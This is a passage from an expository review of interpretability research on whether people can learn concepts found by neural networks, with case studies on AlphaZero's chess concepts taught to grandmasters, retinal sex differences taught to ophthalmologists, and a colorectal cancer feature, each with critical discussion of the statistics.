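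The order of training may also matter. In *Beginning With You*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an image encoder first on NIGHTS and then, in the ordinary way, on captioned images. They report gains across 29 classification benchmarks, the kind of task on which Sundaram and colleagues had found losses. But the later training may have overwritten some of what the encoder learned from human judgements, so the better scores do not show that the finished model organizes images as people do.

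Matching people in other ways has also come with lower accuracy. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) trained vision models to predict recordings of brain activity. For one small model, the correlation with the recordings rose only from 0.529 to 0.535, while task accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%, and four other models showed the same pattern. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and other changes that usually improve classification made models agree less with people about visible distortions in images. Neither study used judgments about what kind of thing an image shows, where Muttenthaler and colleagues found the largest gains in agreement.

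These cases count against the general claim that human constraints reduce accuracy. A strict bottleneck loses accuracy because it discards any information that its list of concepts doesn't capture. Similarity training doesn't have this built-in loss because it rearranges a model's activations without limiting what information they can carry. It can still reduce accuracy if it makes the model represent images too similarly when the task requires distinguishing them.

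### Human-like distances without named features

The same freedom limits what this training does for interpretability. The training compares dot products, which sum contributions from every activation (768 in most of the students). A lizard and a dog may end up close because of one feature for "animal", or because of dozens of features that each contribute a little and have no name.

Even a perfect match to human judgements doesn't determine the individual activations. In the example above, the reweighted activations were (0.5, 1) for the lizard, (0, 2) for the dog and (0.5, 0) for the fern. Rotating all three points by the same angle can give (1.1, 0.2), (1.6, 1.2) and (0.3, −0.4). This preserves every dot product, so the network makes each choice with the same probability as before, but neither activation stands for animals or leaves anymore. A probe could still find the "animal" direction,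 but only if the person using it already had that concept. The model also has no equivalent of a beak score that a birdwatcher could correct.

Human-like similarity might still make features easier to understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision models and analyzed responses from 377 people. In one test, participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps showing where, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, they scored 86 on features from an ImageNet classifier and 71 on features from DINOv2. A model's agreement with people about broad similarities in THINGS predicted its score, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Neither its agreement with people about fine visual similarities nor its performance on visual tasks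 predicted the score.

This is encouraging for Muttenthaler and colleagues' method, which improved broad similarities most. But the correlation rests on six models, none of them trained with that method, and it was weaker and not statistically significant on the triplets from Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues' own dataset. The two studies also seem to rank the models differently. Before alignment, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that their ImageNet classifier matched people on 35% of the THINGS triplets and DINOv2 on 51%, roughly the reverse of what the correlation would suggest. They trained their own classifiers, so differences between the models may explain this. Running the clicking test on the same model before and after alignment would be more informative.

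Such a test would have to measure what people can do with a feature, because their confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand it. When Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features in words, participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but different people's descriptions of those features agreed least.

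## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

The networks described so far learned from photographs, texts or labels that people had produced, so they almost inevitably picked up some human concepts. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. That makes it a good place to look for concepts that people lack.

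Two studies have looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero. The first searched for concepts that chess players already have, while the second searched for ones new to them and tried to teach some of these to four of the world's best players.

### Concepts that players already have

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and the program then chooses its move.

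McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero's network without its search. For a list of human concepts, they used the formulas in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, which programmers wrote to score such things as king safety, mobility and threats. They added 116 formulas of their own, including one that detects whether a player still has both bishops. Because the formulas can label any position automatically, the researchers could train probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games without labeling them by hand. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

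The probes could detect many of the concepts at least partly. In many cases, they detected very little until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. The researchers also tried to predict the network's estimate of the result from only the difference in the two sides' pieces. After 128,000 steps, the weights for each piece had settled close to the values that beginners learn. Material mattered early in training, while mobility and king safety mattered only later.

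Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, described a similar order of learning after watching games between different stages of AlphaZero, before seeing the other results. The version trained for 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the version trained for 16,000, mostly because it could judge what the pieces were worth. The version trained for 64,000 steps stood out for how well it judged king safety. A network trained without human data had therefore learned much of what human players know.

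Probe accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through AlphaZero's 20 blocks of layers, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that the concepts on their list cover only the earlier blocks. They also used a method that splits activations into recurring patterns without any labels, but they could not explain most of the patterns it found in later layers. The probe results don't establish that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves.

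Some human concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero's activations as it improved. During training, Stockfish's score for threats matched the activations increasingly closely at first, then less closely. The network may have replaced this concept with a better one, or it may have dropped details it no longer needed. A probe for the old concept can't distinguish between these explanations.

The probes' mistakes sometimes revealed more than their successes. The researchers looked at the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of them the prediction was too favorable to White, and in all 12 Black was about to lose its queen in an exchange. Stockfish's formula ignores such exchanges because its search handles them separately. AlphaZero's network apparently looks slightly ahead by itself, and the researchers noticed this only because the human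 concept didn't fit.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in another network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. Their best probes for six strategic concepts, such as control of the center, were about 80% to 85% accurate in early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15. They call the later representations "alien", which goes further than the data support. A concept may fade from the later layers because the network has finished using it, so its absence does not show that an unknown concept has replaced it.

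### Finding a direction without a name for it

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) started from the program's choices instead of a list of concepts. Five of its six authors, including Been Kim, had worked on the first study. The team reasoned that if AlphaZero chooses one plan over another, something in its activations should distinguish the two, whether or not people have a word for it.

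The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points in Elo, the standard measure of chess strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Choosing these positions favors ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, which are less likely to be elementary.

For each position, the search produces a tree of possible continuations. The researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and a line that it rejected, leaving out pairs that the search had rated about equally. They ran the positions along both lines through the network and recorded the activations at one layer. Call these *z*ₜ⁺ for the chosen line after *t* moves and *z*ₜ⁻ for the rejected one. The concept is a vector *v* that solves this problem:

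minimize ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v·z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v·z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to the end of the line.

‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*. Minimizing it sets most entries to exactly zero, so the vector uses few activations. The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step. A vector of zeros would satisfy them, so in practice the problem also needs a minimum margin between the two sides.

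Suppose a layer has three activations and each line lasts two moves:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first move | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| After the second move | (4, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 1, −1) |

With a margin of 1, the solution is *v* = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a difference of exactly 1 after each move. Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line after both moves. The second is no higher after the first move, and the third is higher after one move but lower after the other.

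A plan may also aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. The inequality is then reversed, and *v* represents what the chosen line avoids. To reduce the number of vectors that fit by accident, Schut and colleagues also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off later, so the vector had to distinguish the plan from several alternatives instead of one.

Even so, finding such a vector proves very little. The layers Schut and colleagues used have 16,384 activations, and one position supplies far fewer inequalities, so some vector will nearly always separate the lines. Similarly, a long enough list of irrelevant concepts can reproduce any linear classifier. The researchers acknowledge that many of their vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to only a single position. Their case for having found machine-only concepts therefore depends on how they filtered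 the candidates.

### Filtering for concepts worth teaching

The researchers first filtered the candidate vectors by teachability. For each vector, they searched for other positions where it separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They called these positions prototypes and split them randomly into training and test sets.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but seemed not to have learned the concept. The researchers used the latest version that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained the student to match the finished program's move probabilities on the training prototypes, then counted how often the two chose the same move on the test prototypes.

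Any student might improve after studying a much stronger player, so the researchers trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the published examples, the students that studied a concept improved much more on new positions for that concept than this copy did. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 further training steps of self-play.

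This comparison is the best evidence that the vectors pick out something reusable. But students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better than students trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions, so the prototypes may have been better training material in general, besides teaching a particular concept. The students also shared their design and early training with their teacher, so a person may still be unable to learn a concept that passes this test.

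The second filter was novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and for positions from grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector as a weighted sum of *k* directions from one set. The novelty score is

*E*_human(*k*) − *E*_AlphaZero(*k*),

where *E* is the error that remains after the best possible reconstruction. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried.

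The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of those left, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

The novelty filter is the weaker of the two filters. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so directions taken from those games have a built-in advantage in reconstructing them. The filter also compares a concept with the positions grandmasters have reached in play, not with what they know, and a grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely get a chance to use it.

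Schut and colleagues also argue more broadly that AlphaZero's games contain something new. At layer 19, the activations from 17,184 positions in its games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. Greater variety on the board does not explain the difference, because the raw board positions spanned almost the same number of directions (728 and 730, respectively). The result suggests that the network represents distinctions in its own games that seldom arise in human ones. However, the gap is only about 5%, and a direction is not necessarily a useful concept.

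### Four grandmasters, three phases

The researchers then tested whether people could learn the remaining concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts.

In the first phase, the grandmasters solved four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles together with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved four new puzzles per concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They never told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together or what each concept was, so the players had to work out any common idea from the examples. This also meant that the researchers didn't have to find words for concepts that may not have any.

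An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The last grandmaster's second score is uncertain. The published table lists it as 7 of 15, but the listed improvement of 6 percentage points would fit 7 of 16. So does the 44% reported in the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). The difference hardly affects the total.

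All four players improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

### A concept that one grandmaster seemed to learn

The most detailed example of success is a concept on which one grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster played 9.Be3, moving a bishop to a sensible square near the center. AlphaZero instead played 9.Bg5, attacking from further up the board. Black chases the bishop away by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

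The detour, though it looks pointless, leaves Black's pawn on h6, which weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White gets no checkmate or other quick return and continues to develop the remaining pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6 and is lost if it is not.

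The solution to a second puzzle for the same concept began with a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. It prepares White to advance and sacrifice a pawn directly in front of White's king, which gains space and opens the position at a bad time for Black. The grandmaster missed this too. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained clearly why the queen move was useful but called the later pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues report in the preprint that, in the final phase, the same player found AlphaZero's moves in two new positions for the concept, 24.Bb3 and 22...Bc6.

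It is hard to say exactly what the player learned. In each of the first two puzzles, a quiet move prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly in those terms, but they acknowledge that it is not obvious what makes these examples a single concept for AlphaZero. They also found links between the new vector and the human concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give some idea of what the concept is for, but a reader could not find 9.Bg5 from them.

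### A concept that did not transfer

The preprint also describes a concept where studying did not help. In the first phase, before any teaching, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, the pawn advance 33.g4. In the third phase, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's solution to a new puzzle for the same concept, which was another pawn advance, 18.a4.

A single answer is weak evidence of whether a player has understood a concept. The teaching can't have led the player to 33.g4, and the player may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to the concept vector. Rejecting 18.a4 doesn't prove that the player had not understood the concept either, because someone can grasp an idea and still misjudge whether it works in a given position. Schut and colleagues mention overthinking and differences in difficulty as other possible reasons for failures.

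Overall, the grandmasters solved 13 of the 52 initial puzzles before they were taught the concepts. Either they already had some of these supposedly new concepts, or a player can often find the right move without the concept that led AlphaZero to it. The second possibility also makes the correct answers in the third phase harder to interpret.

### Other explanations for the improvement

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of grandmasters. When Schut and colleagues taught the student networks, they trained some copies on random AlphaZero positions to measure how much of the improvement came from the concept. A second group of grandmasters could likewise have studied the same number of random AlphaZero positions, with the program's lines, and then taken the same final test. Without such a group, nobody can tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just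 got used to AlphaZero's style.

Schut and colleagues raise a version of this objection, noting that studying the solutions may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. They reply that top players search for such moves anyway, so they should be harder to prime. That seems only partly convincing, because the players had just seen a series of puzzles in which the natural move was often wrong. A crude rule such as "distrust the obvious move" might have helped them on the next set.

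Ordinary exposure to strong programs seems to change how experts play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence was stronger after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 than before it, which brought professionals' play closer to that of the strongest programs. Many professionals had trained with programs, but nobody had extracted concepts for them. The evidence is only observational, and the increase began around 2008, before programs could beat the best players. Still, it makes general exposure a serious alternative explanation for the grandmasters' progress.

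The puzzles also differed between the first and third phases. Random assignment prevents a systematic bias, but with only four puzzles per concept, one set could easily be harder than the other. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the results can't separate puzzle difficulty from the effect of teaching. If two players had studied the same concepts and taken the two sets in opposite orders, differences in difficulty would have largely canceled out.

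The gain could more easily be due to chance than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which puts the gain about seven standard errors above zero. The average matches the 11 extra puzzles the players solved over 13 concepts, but the standard error does not fit the other published figures. Because scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, the standard error must be at least about 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. A simpler test ignores the size of the changes. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, and the test treats the concepts as independent even though only four people took part.

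Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would require a larger one. They did not test whether the players remembered the concepts later or whether their play improved.

### When AlphaZero's move is the right answer

The scoring assumes AlphaZero's move is the best one to learn. This is usually reasonable because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but a player who found another good move would get no credit. In one endgame, AlphaZero's solution was 58...g4, which draws. Schut and colleagues report in the preprint that a grandmaster considered this move wrong in practice.

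The disagreement may come from different goals. AlphaZero learned to play well against itself, whereas a person may prefer a line that a tired opponent is likely to misplay. A strong move can also depend on a long series of accurate moves afterward. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that engines often recommend lines that most players, especially nonexperts, can't carry out. World champions can carry out more of them, but the grandmaster study tested only whether they could find AlphaZero's move, not whether they could win with it.

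Matching AlphaZero's moves may show that a grandmaster has learned its concept, but not that the concept is worth learning. A follow-up could have the grandmasters play on from the test positions against a strong opponent, to test whether the new plans work when they carry them out themselves.

Schut and colleagues chose the concepts partly because a student network could learn them. This doesn't make the human result circular, since no person's performance influenced the choice. But the scores apply only to the fewer than 2% of candidates that survived the filters, so they don't indicate how many of AlphaZero's other concepts people could learn. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction using few activations, and it assumes that one concept explains a whole plan, so it would miss concepts with a more complicated form.

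### New concepts or new uses for old ones

A skeptic could accept that the grandmasters learned something and still doubt that the concept they learned was unique to machines. Provoking a weakness, sacrificing a queen and gaining space are all standard chess ideas. AlphaZero combined them in positions where a human player would not think to. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) takes roughly this view, suggesting that existing vocabulary is approximately sufficient for any single chess position. It argues that mathematics is different because a single problem can require a concept that nobody has yet.

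Schut and colleagues would partly agree. They count as superhuman both knowledge that people lack altogether and new ways of reasoning with knowledge people already have. They suggest that people learn early which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero developed without those habits. For example, AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, the grandmasters may have learned when to use ideas they already had. That would still be reusable knowledge, and so a concept in Kim's sense.

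The distinction matters for the case against constraining networks, because a chess program limited to human-named concepts could still learn new combinations of them if its final step were flexible enough. People might find those combinations as hard to follow as unnamed features.

One way to investigate this is to see how much ordinary chess ideas can explain. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write chess ideas as short programs that return true or false for a position. Their method keeps an idea if it is true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain why one move is better than another, it selects ideas that tend to be true after the better move and false after the weaker one.

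They tested each idea on 24 new positions. Eight came after the better move, eight came after the weaker move, and eight came after the better move and a later mistake that gave the advantage away. An idea's score was its lowest accuracy on the three groups. Scoring this way exposes explanations that fit only superficially. For instance, "Black has a pawn on d6" distinguished the examples in one case but remained true after the advantage had gone.

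The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 3.1% when asked directly for explanations and 29.6% with the new method, still below the average of about 35% expected from answering at random for each position. Using the known answers to choose the best idea from all eight models for each position raised the score to 66%. Named ideas can therefore account for much of the difference between good and bad continuations, but the models seldom identified which idea applied. This fits the suggestion that knowing when to use a concept is the difficult part. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because the failures may reflect how well language models write chess rules rather than the limits of human chess vocabulary.

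Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players to compare explanations. The players preferred those from the new method 60% of the time, but when two of them judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. Expert opinion is therefore a rather noisy measure of how good a chess explanation is. The grandmaster study tested more directly whether players had learned anything, by asking them to solve new positions.

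Other researchers would struggle to repeat that study exactly because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games. The study's researchers published the puzzles but withheld the grandmasters' individual answers to protect their privacy. The method can still be used on other networks. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies a similar contrast between good and bad lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. Anyone can inspect that network, so researchers could run a larger study with a comparison group without relying on DeepMind.

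Testing a second network would also help show whether these concepts are general to chess or specific to one program. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting points and compared how the resulting versions replied to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. One version gave 93% of its probability to a knight move, while another gave 89% to a pawn move. Human experts consider the two moves about equally good. If training runs can differ this much on an opening move, some of the concepts taught to the grandmasters may be specific to the version of AlphaZero they came from.

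## Teaching ophthalmologists a difference that a network found in the retina

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts from examples, with no description in words. In a study of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, researchers instead looked at what a network seemed to respond to, wrote down possible differences in anatomy, and taught people the ones that held up.

Telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina has no medical use, but it is a good test case because networks can do it and eye doctors could not. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained a network on 173,819 photographs (*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, 2021), and it reached an AUC of 0.93. An earlier network, trained on about ten times as many, had reached 0.97. Korot and colleagues' network identified the sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs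 from the collection it was trained on, but in only 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Accuracy fell mostly in eyes with disease at the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. It was 69.4% in those eyes and 85.4% in the hospital's other patients.

### From heat maps to measurements

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, worked in four phases. They first trained their own network on about 3,300 photographs, using only healthy eyes so that it could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. The network's AUC was 0.73 on new photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on new photographs from a public collection.

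In the second phase, the researchers looked for patterns in saliency maps and in photographs altered step by step to strengthen the network's "male" or "female" output. The saliency maps mostly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Strengthening the "male" output added thick, vessel-like tubes and made the optic disc stand out more. The researchers used these observations to write 14 hypotheses, for example that male eyes have more vessel branches.

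Saliency maps have a poor record as explanations, but here they only had to suggest hypotheses. A hypothesis based on a misleading map would probably fail the later tests. The method can still miss patterns that nobody notices or can put into words.

In the third phase, the researchers measured each of the 14 proposed differences in 100 new photographs and kept nine. In the fourth, they measured those nine in 400 more photographs, corrected for multiple tests, and kept five. The effect sizes below are the differences between the male and female averages, in standard deviations.

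| Expected in male eyes | Effect in 100 photographs | Effect in 400 photographs | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More vessel junctions (nodes) | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearer the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
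| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel coverage overall | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| More vessel coverage in the lower quarter nearer the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |

Every effect shrank on the second test, which is normal when the first test is small, because the differences that pass it tend to be exaggerated by chance. Without the fourth phase, the researchers would have taught people four differences that did not hold up, including one of the largest on the list.

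The surviving differences are real but small. Someone who counted junctions perfectly and always chose the eye with more of them as the male one would be right about 58% of the time. The 400 photographs also came from the same hospital as some of the training data, so the differences may not hold everywhere.

### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each of 100 trials, participants saw one male and one female retina side by side and tried to pick the male one. They were not told whether they were right.

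Training took about 15 minutes. Participants watched an illustrated presentation of the differences, such as the brighter ring around the optic disc in female eyes. They then practiced on 50 pairs, seeing the correct answer after each choice, and took the 100-trial test again.

| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
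| Nonexperts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before training, neither group did better than chance. The ophthalmologists improved by 14 percentage points. Dividing that gain by the typical spread of individual scores, about 5 points, gives an effect size of *d* = 2.63, which is very large by the usual standards of psychology. An average score after training was higher than almost any score before it. The ophthalmologists still weren't good at the task, since they were wrong about a third of the time.

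Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older study of telling male from female day-old chicks, which normally takes long experience. In that study, novices quickly matched the professionals once someone had identified a simple cue and explained it. The hard part of such tasks may be finding the cue rather than learning to use it.

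Like the grandmaster study, this one had no comparison group, so the gain could have come from the list of differences or just from practice with feedback. The measurements give some reason to suspect practice. If the five surviving differences were independent, they would combine to an effect of √(0.27² + 0.30² + 0.21² + 0.19² + 0.24²), or about 0.55 standard deviations, and someone using all five perfectly would be right about 65% of the time. The true limit is probably lower, because an eye with more branches also tends to have more junctions and a greater total vessel length. Yet participants judging by eye averaged 66%. They may have picked up other cues from the practice pairs, or they may have judged the vessels better than the measuring software did. A group that practiced without the presentation would have helped separate these possibilities.

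Nobody tested the participants again days or weeks later. The only hint about how well the learning lasts is the drop in scores from practice to the final test, which was 8 points for the ophthalmologists and 14 for the nonexperts. Scores may have dropped because the practice pairs were easier or because some of the learning depended on continued feedback. The feedback could not have given away the answer to a practice pair, because it came after each choice.

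### How much of the network's ability the list recovers

The participants' scores can be compared with the network's AUC because both measure how often the male eye is picked out of a random male-female pair. The participants' 66% matches the network's result on the public collection and is 7 points below its result on the Vancouver photographs. Delavari and colleagues describe the participants and the network as on par, which they consider consistent with people having learned all the knowledge extracted from the network.

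The participants clearly learned something about retinas, but similar scores are weak evidence that they learned what the network does, because two observers can be right equally often while relying on different cues. The study scored participants on whether they identified the patient's sex, not on whether they could predict the network's answer. Checking whether people and the network got the same pairs wrong would have been more informative.

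The list recovers much less when measured against stronger networks. Their AUCs of 0.93 to 0.97 are 43 to 47 points above chance, while the participants were 16 points above it, roughly a third as far. The comparison is rough because the photographs were different. Ipek Oruç, who led the study, told the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute that the shortfall points to further differences that nobody has found yet. People may be unable to see some of them. Korot and colleagues, whose network was still right on 77.0% of photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, suggest that it picks up variations in brightness too subtle for a person to notice.

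People have also learned to tell sex from fundus photographs fairly well without looking inside a network. A Japanese team reports in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* that a simple statistical model reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults, using measurements clinicians already knew, such as the angles of vessels and the color around the optic disc. That is higher than the AUC of Delavari and colleagues' network. The 0.78 may be somewhat too high, because it rests on only 111 photographs, and Delavari and colleagues object that the team tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests. Still, the networks may have helped people most by showing that there was a difference to find.

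The participants also learned a new fact about existing concepts, not a concept that only the network had. Ophthalmologists could already name and measure vessel length and the brightness of a ring, and the new fact was that these differ between the sexes. A concept bottleneck model could have revealed the same relation if someone had thought to include vessel branches in its list of concepts. The researchers tested whether the differences exist in eyes, not whether the network uses them, so the network's own features remain unidentified.

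The list may not transfer to diseased eyes either. In a follow-up, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images from patients whose diabetes had damaged the retina. The saliency maps now highlighted the center of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers hypothesized from this that the disease may progress differently in the two sexes, but they have not yet tested the hypothesis or taught it to anyone.

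### A cancer feature taught from pictures

Unlike the retinal study, *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) reports how much of the variation in a network's scores other features explain. The network was trained to predict from microscope slides whether patients with bowel cancer would survive. Clinical features that doctors already record, such as how far the tumor has spread, explained only 18% of the variation in its scores. A second network then sorted small patches of tissue into 200 groups by appearance. The amounts of each group in a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variation, and ten of the groups explained about 60%.

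Patches in the group with the highest risk scores showed small clusters of abnormal tumor cells next to fat. After studying examples, five people correctly judged 87% to 95.5% of 200 new patches. The two pathologists among them did no better than the other three. The amount of this feature, measured by software, predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.68, close to the full network's 0.69 to 0.70. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) later found that pathologists could learn to score the feature consistently, and that their scores separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients in new cases.

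This is better evidence than the retinal study that people can learn a feature a network relies on. But other pathologists had independently described a similar warning sign, in which tumor cells touch fat directly. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, found this direct contact in 67% of the published example patches, including all 25 of the most typical ones. Among tumors without direct contact, those with the network's feature did not have significantly worse outcomes. There were only 138 such tumors, so this is not conclusive, but it suggests that the human concept may be more precise. If so, people gain most by refining a network's feature rather than adopting it unchanged.

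### Measuring what people learn

Few studies of people working with AI could detect this kind of learning. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined 74 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Only ten gave participants the correct answers as they went along, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials.

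Berger and colleagues also found that explanations seemed to help only alongside feedback. When people got explanations but no feedback, person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may be responsible.

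Most controlled studies of training teach diagnoses that doctors already know. The largest, *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports two randomized experiments with 576 medical novices learning to recognize lung cancer on CT scans. In the first, an instructor went through ten cases, either with or without an AI system's output. The output outlined the suspicious spot, gave a probability of cancer and listed seven properties such as volume. When the novices later worked without AI, those who had seen the output were right on 71.0% of scans, compared with 67.8% for those who had not.

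The second experiment removed most of the listed properties, leaving little more than the outlined spot and the probability. Novices trained this way were right on 82.4% of later scans, against 77.8% for the comparison group. People can therefore learn from a network's judgments without a list of the features behind them. He and colleagues describe this effect as smaller than the one with the properties listed, but accuracy rose more, by nearly 5 points compared with about 3. The two experiments tested different people on different numbers of scans, so comparing them doesn't show whether naming the features helps. Another group scored highest, at 87.7%, after using the AI on 15 test scans and then losing access to it.

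Smaller studies have mixed results. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), trainees took four rounds of exams, each including the same 200 cases. One group trained with AI detected 68% to 72% of the affected cases, compared with 55% to 63% for a conventionally trained group. Because the cases were repeated, it is hard to separate skill from memory. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, overall scores were similar with and without AI. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes a trial in which AI training helped students find hip fractures and another in which it made no significant difference for chest X-rays. This may be partly because the first trial used 100 practice cases and the second used only 15.

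Teaching many people from one network also makes them more likely to share the same mistakes. He and colleagues calculated how groups of three novices would do if they decided by majority vote, which helps most when people make different mistakes. In the first experiment, groups trained with AI and working without it scored 6.4 points lower than they would have if their mistakes had been independent, compared with 5.1 points for groups trained without AI. The AI-trained groups were still more accurate overall, but a hospital that trained all its radiologists this way would gain less from second opinions than you would expect from their individual scores.

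## Evaluations that reward only known concepts

Before anyone can teach people a network's concepts, researchers have to pick out promising features from thousands of candidates, and they need to know which methods do this well. Most of their tests compare features with concepts people already have, so a method that finds only familiar concepts can score higher than one that also finds new ones. For example, sparse autoencoders look for features without a list of concepts, but researchers often grade them with one.

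### How a sparse autoencoder works

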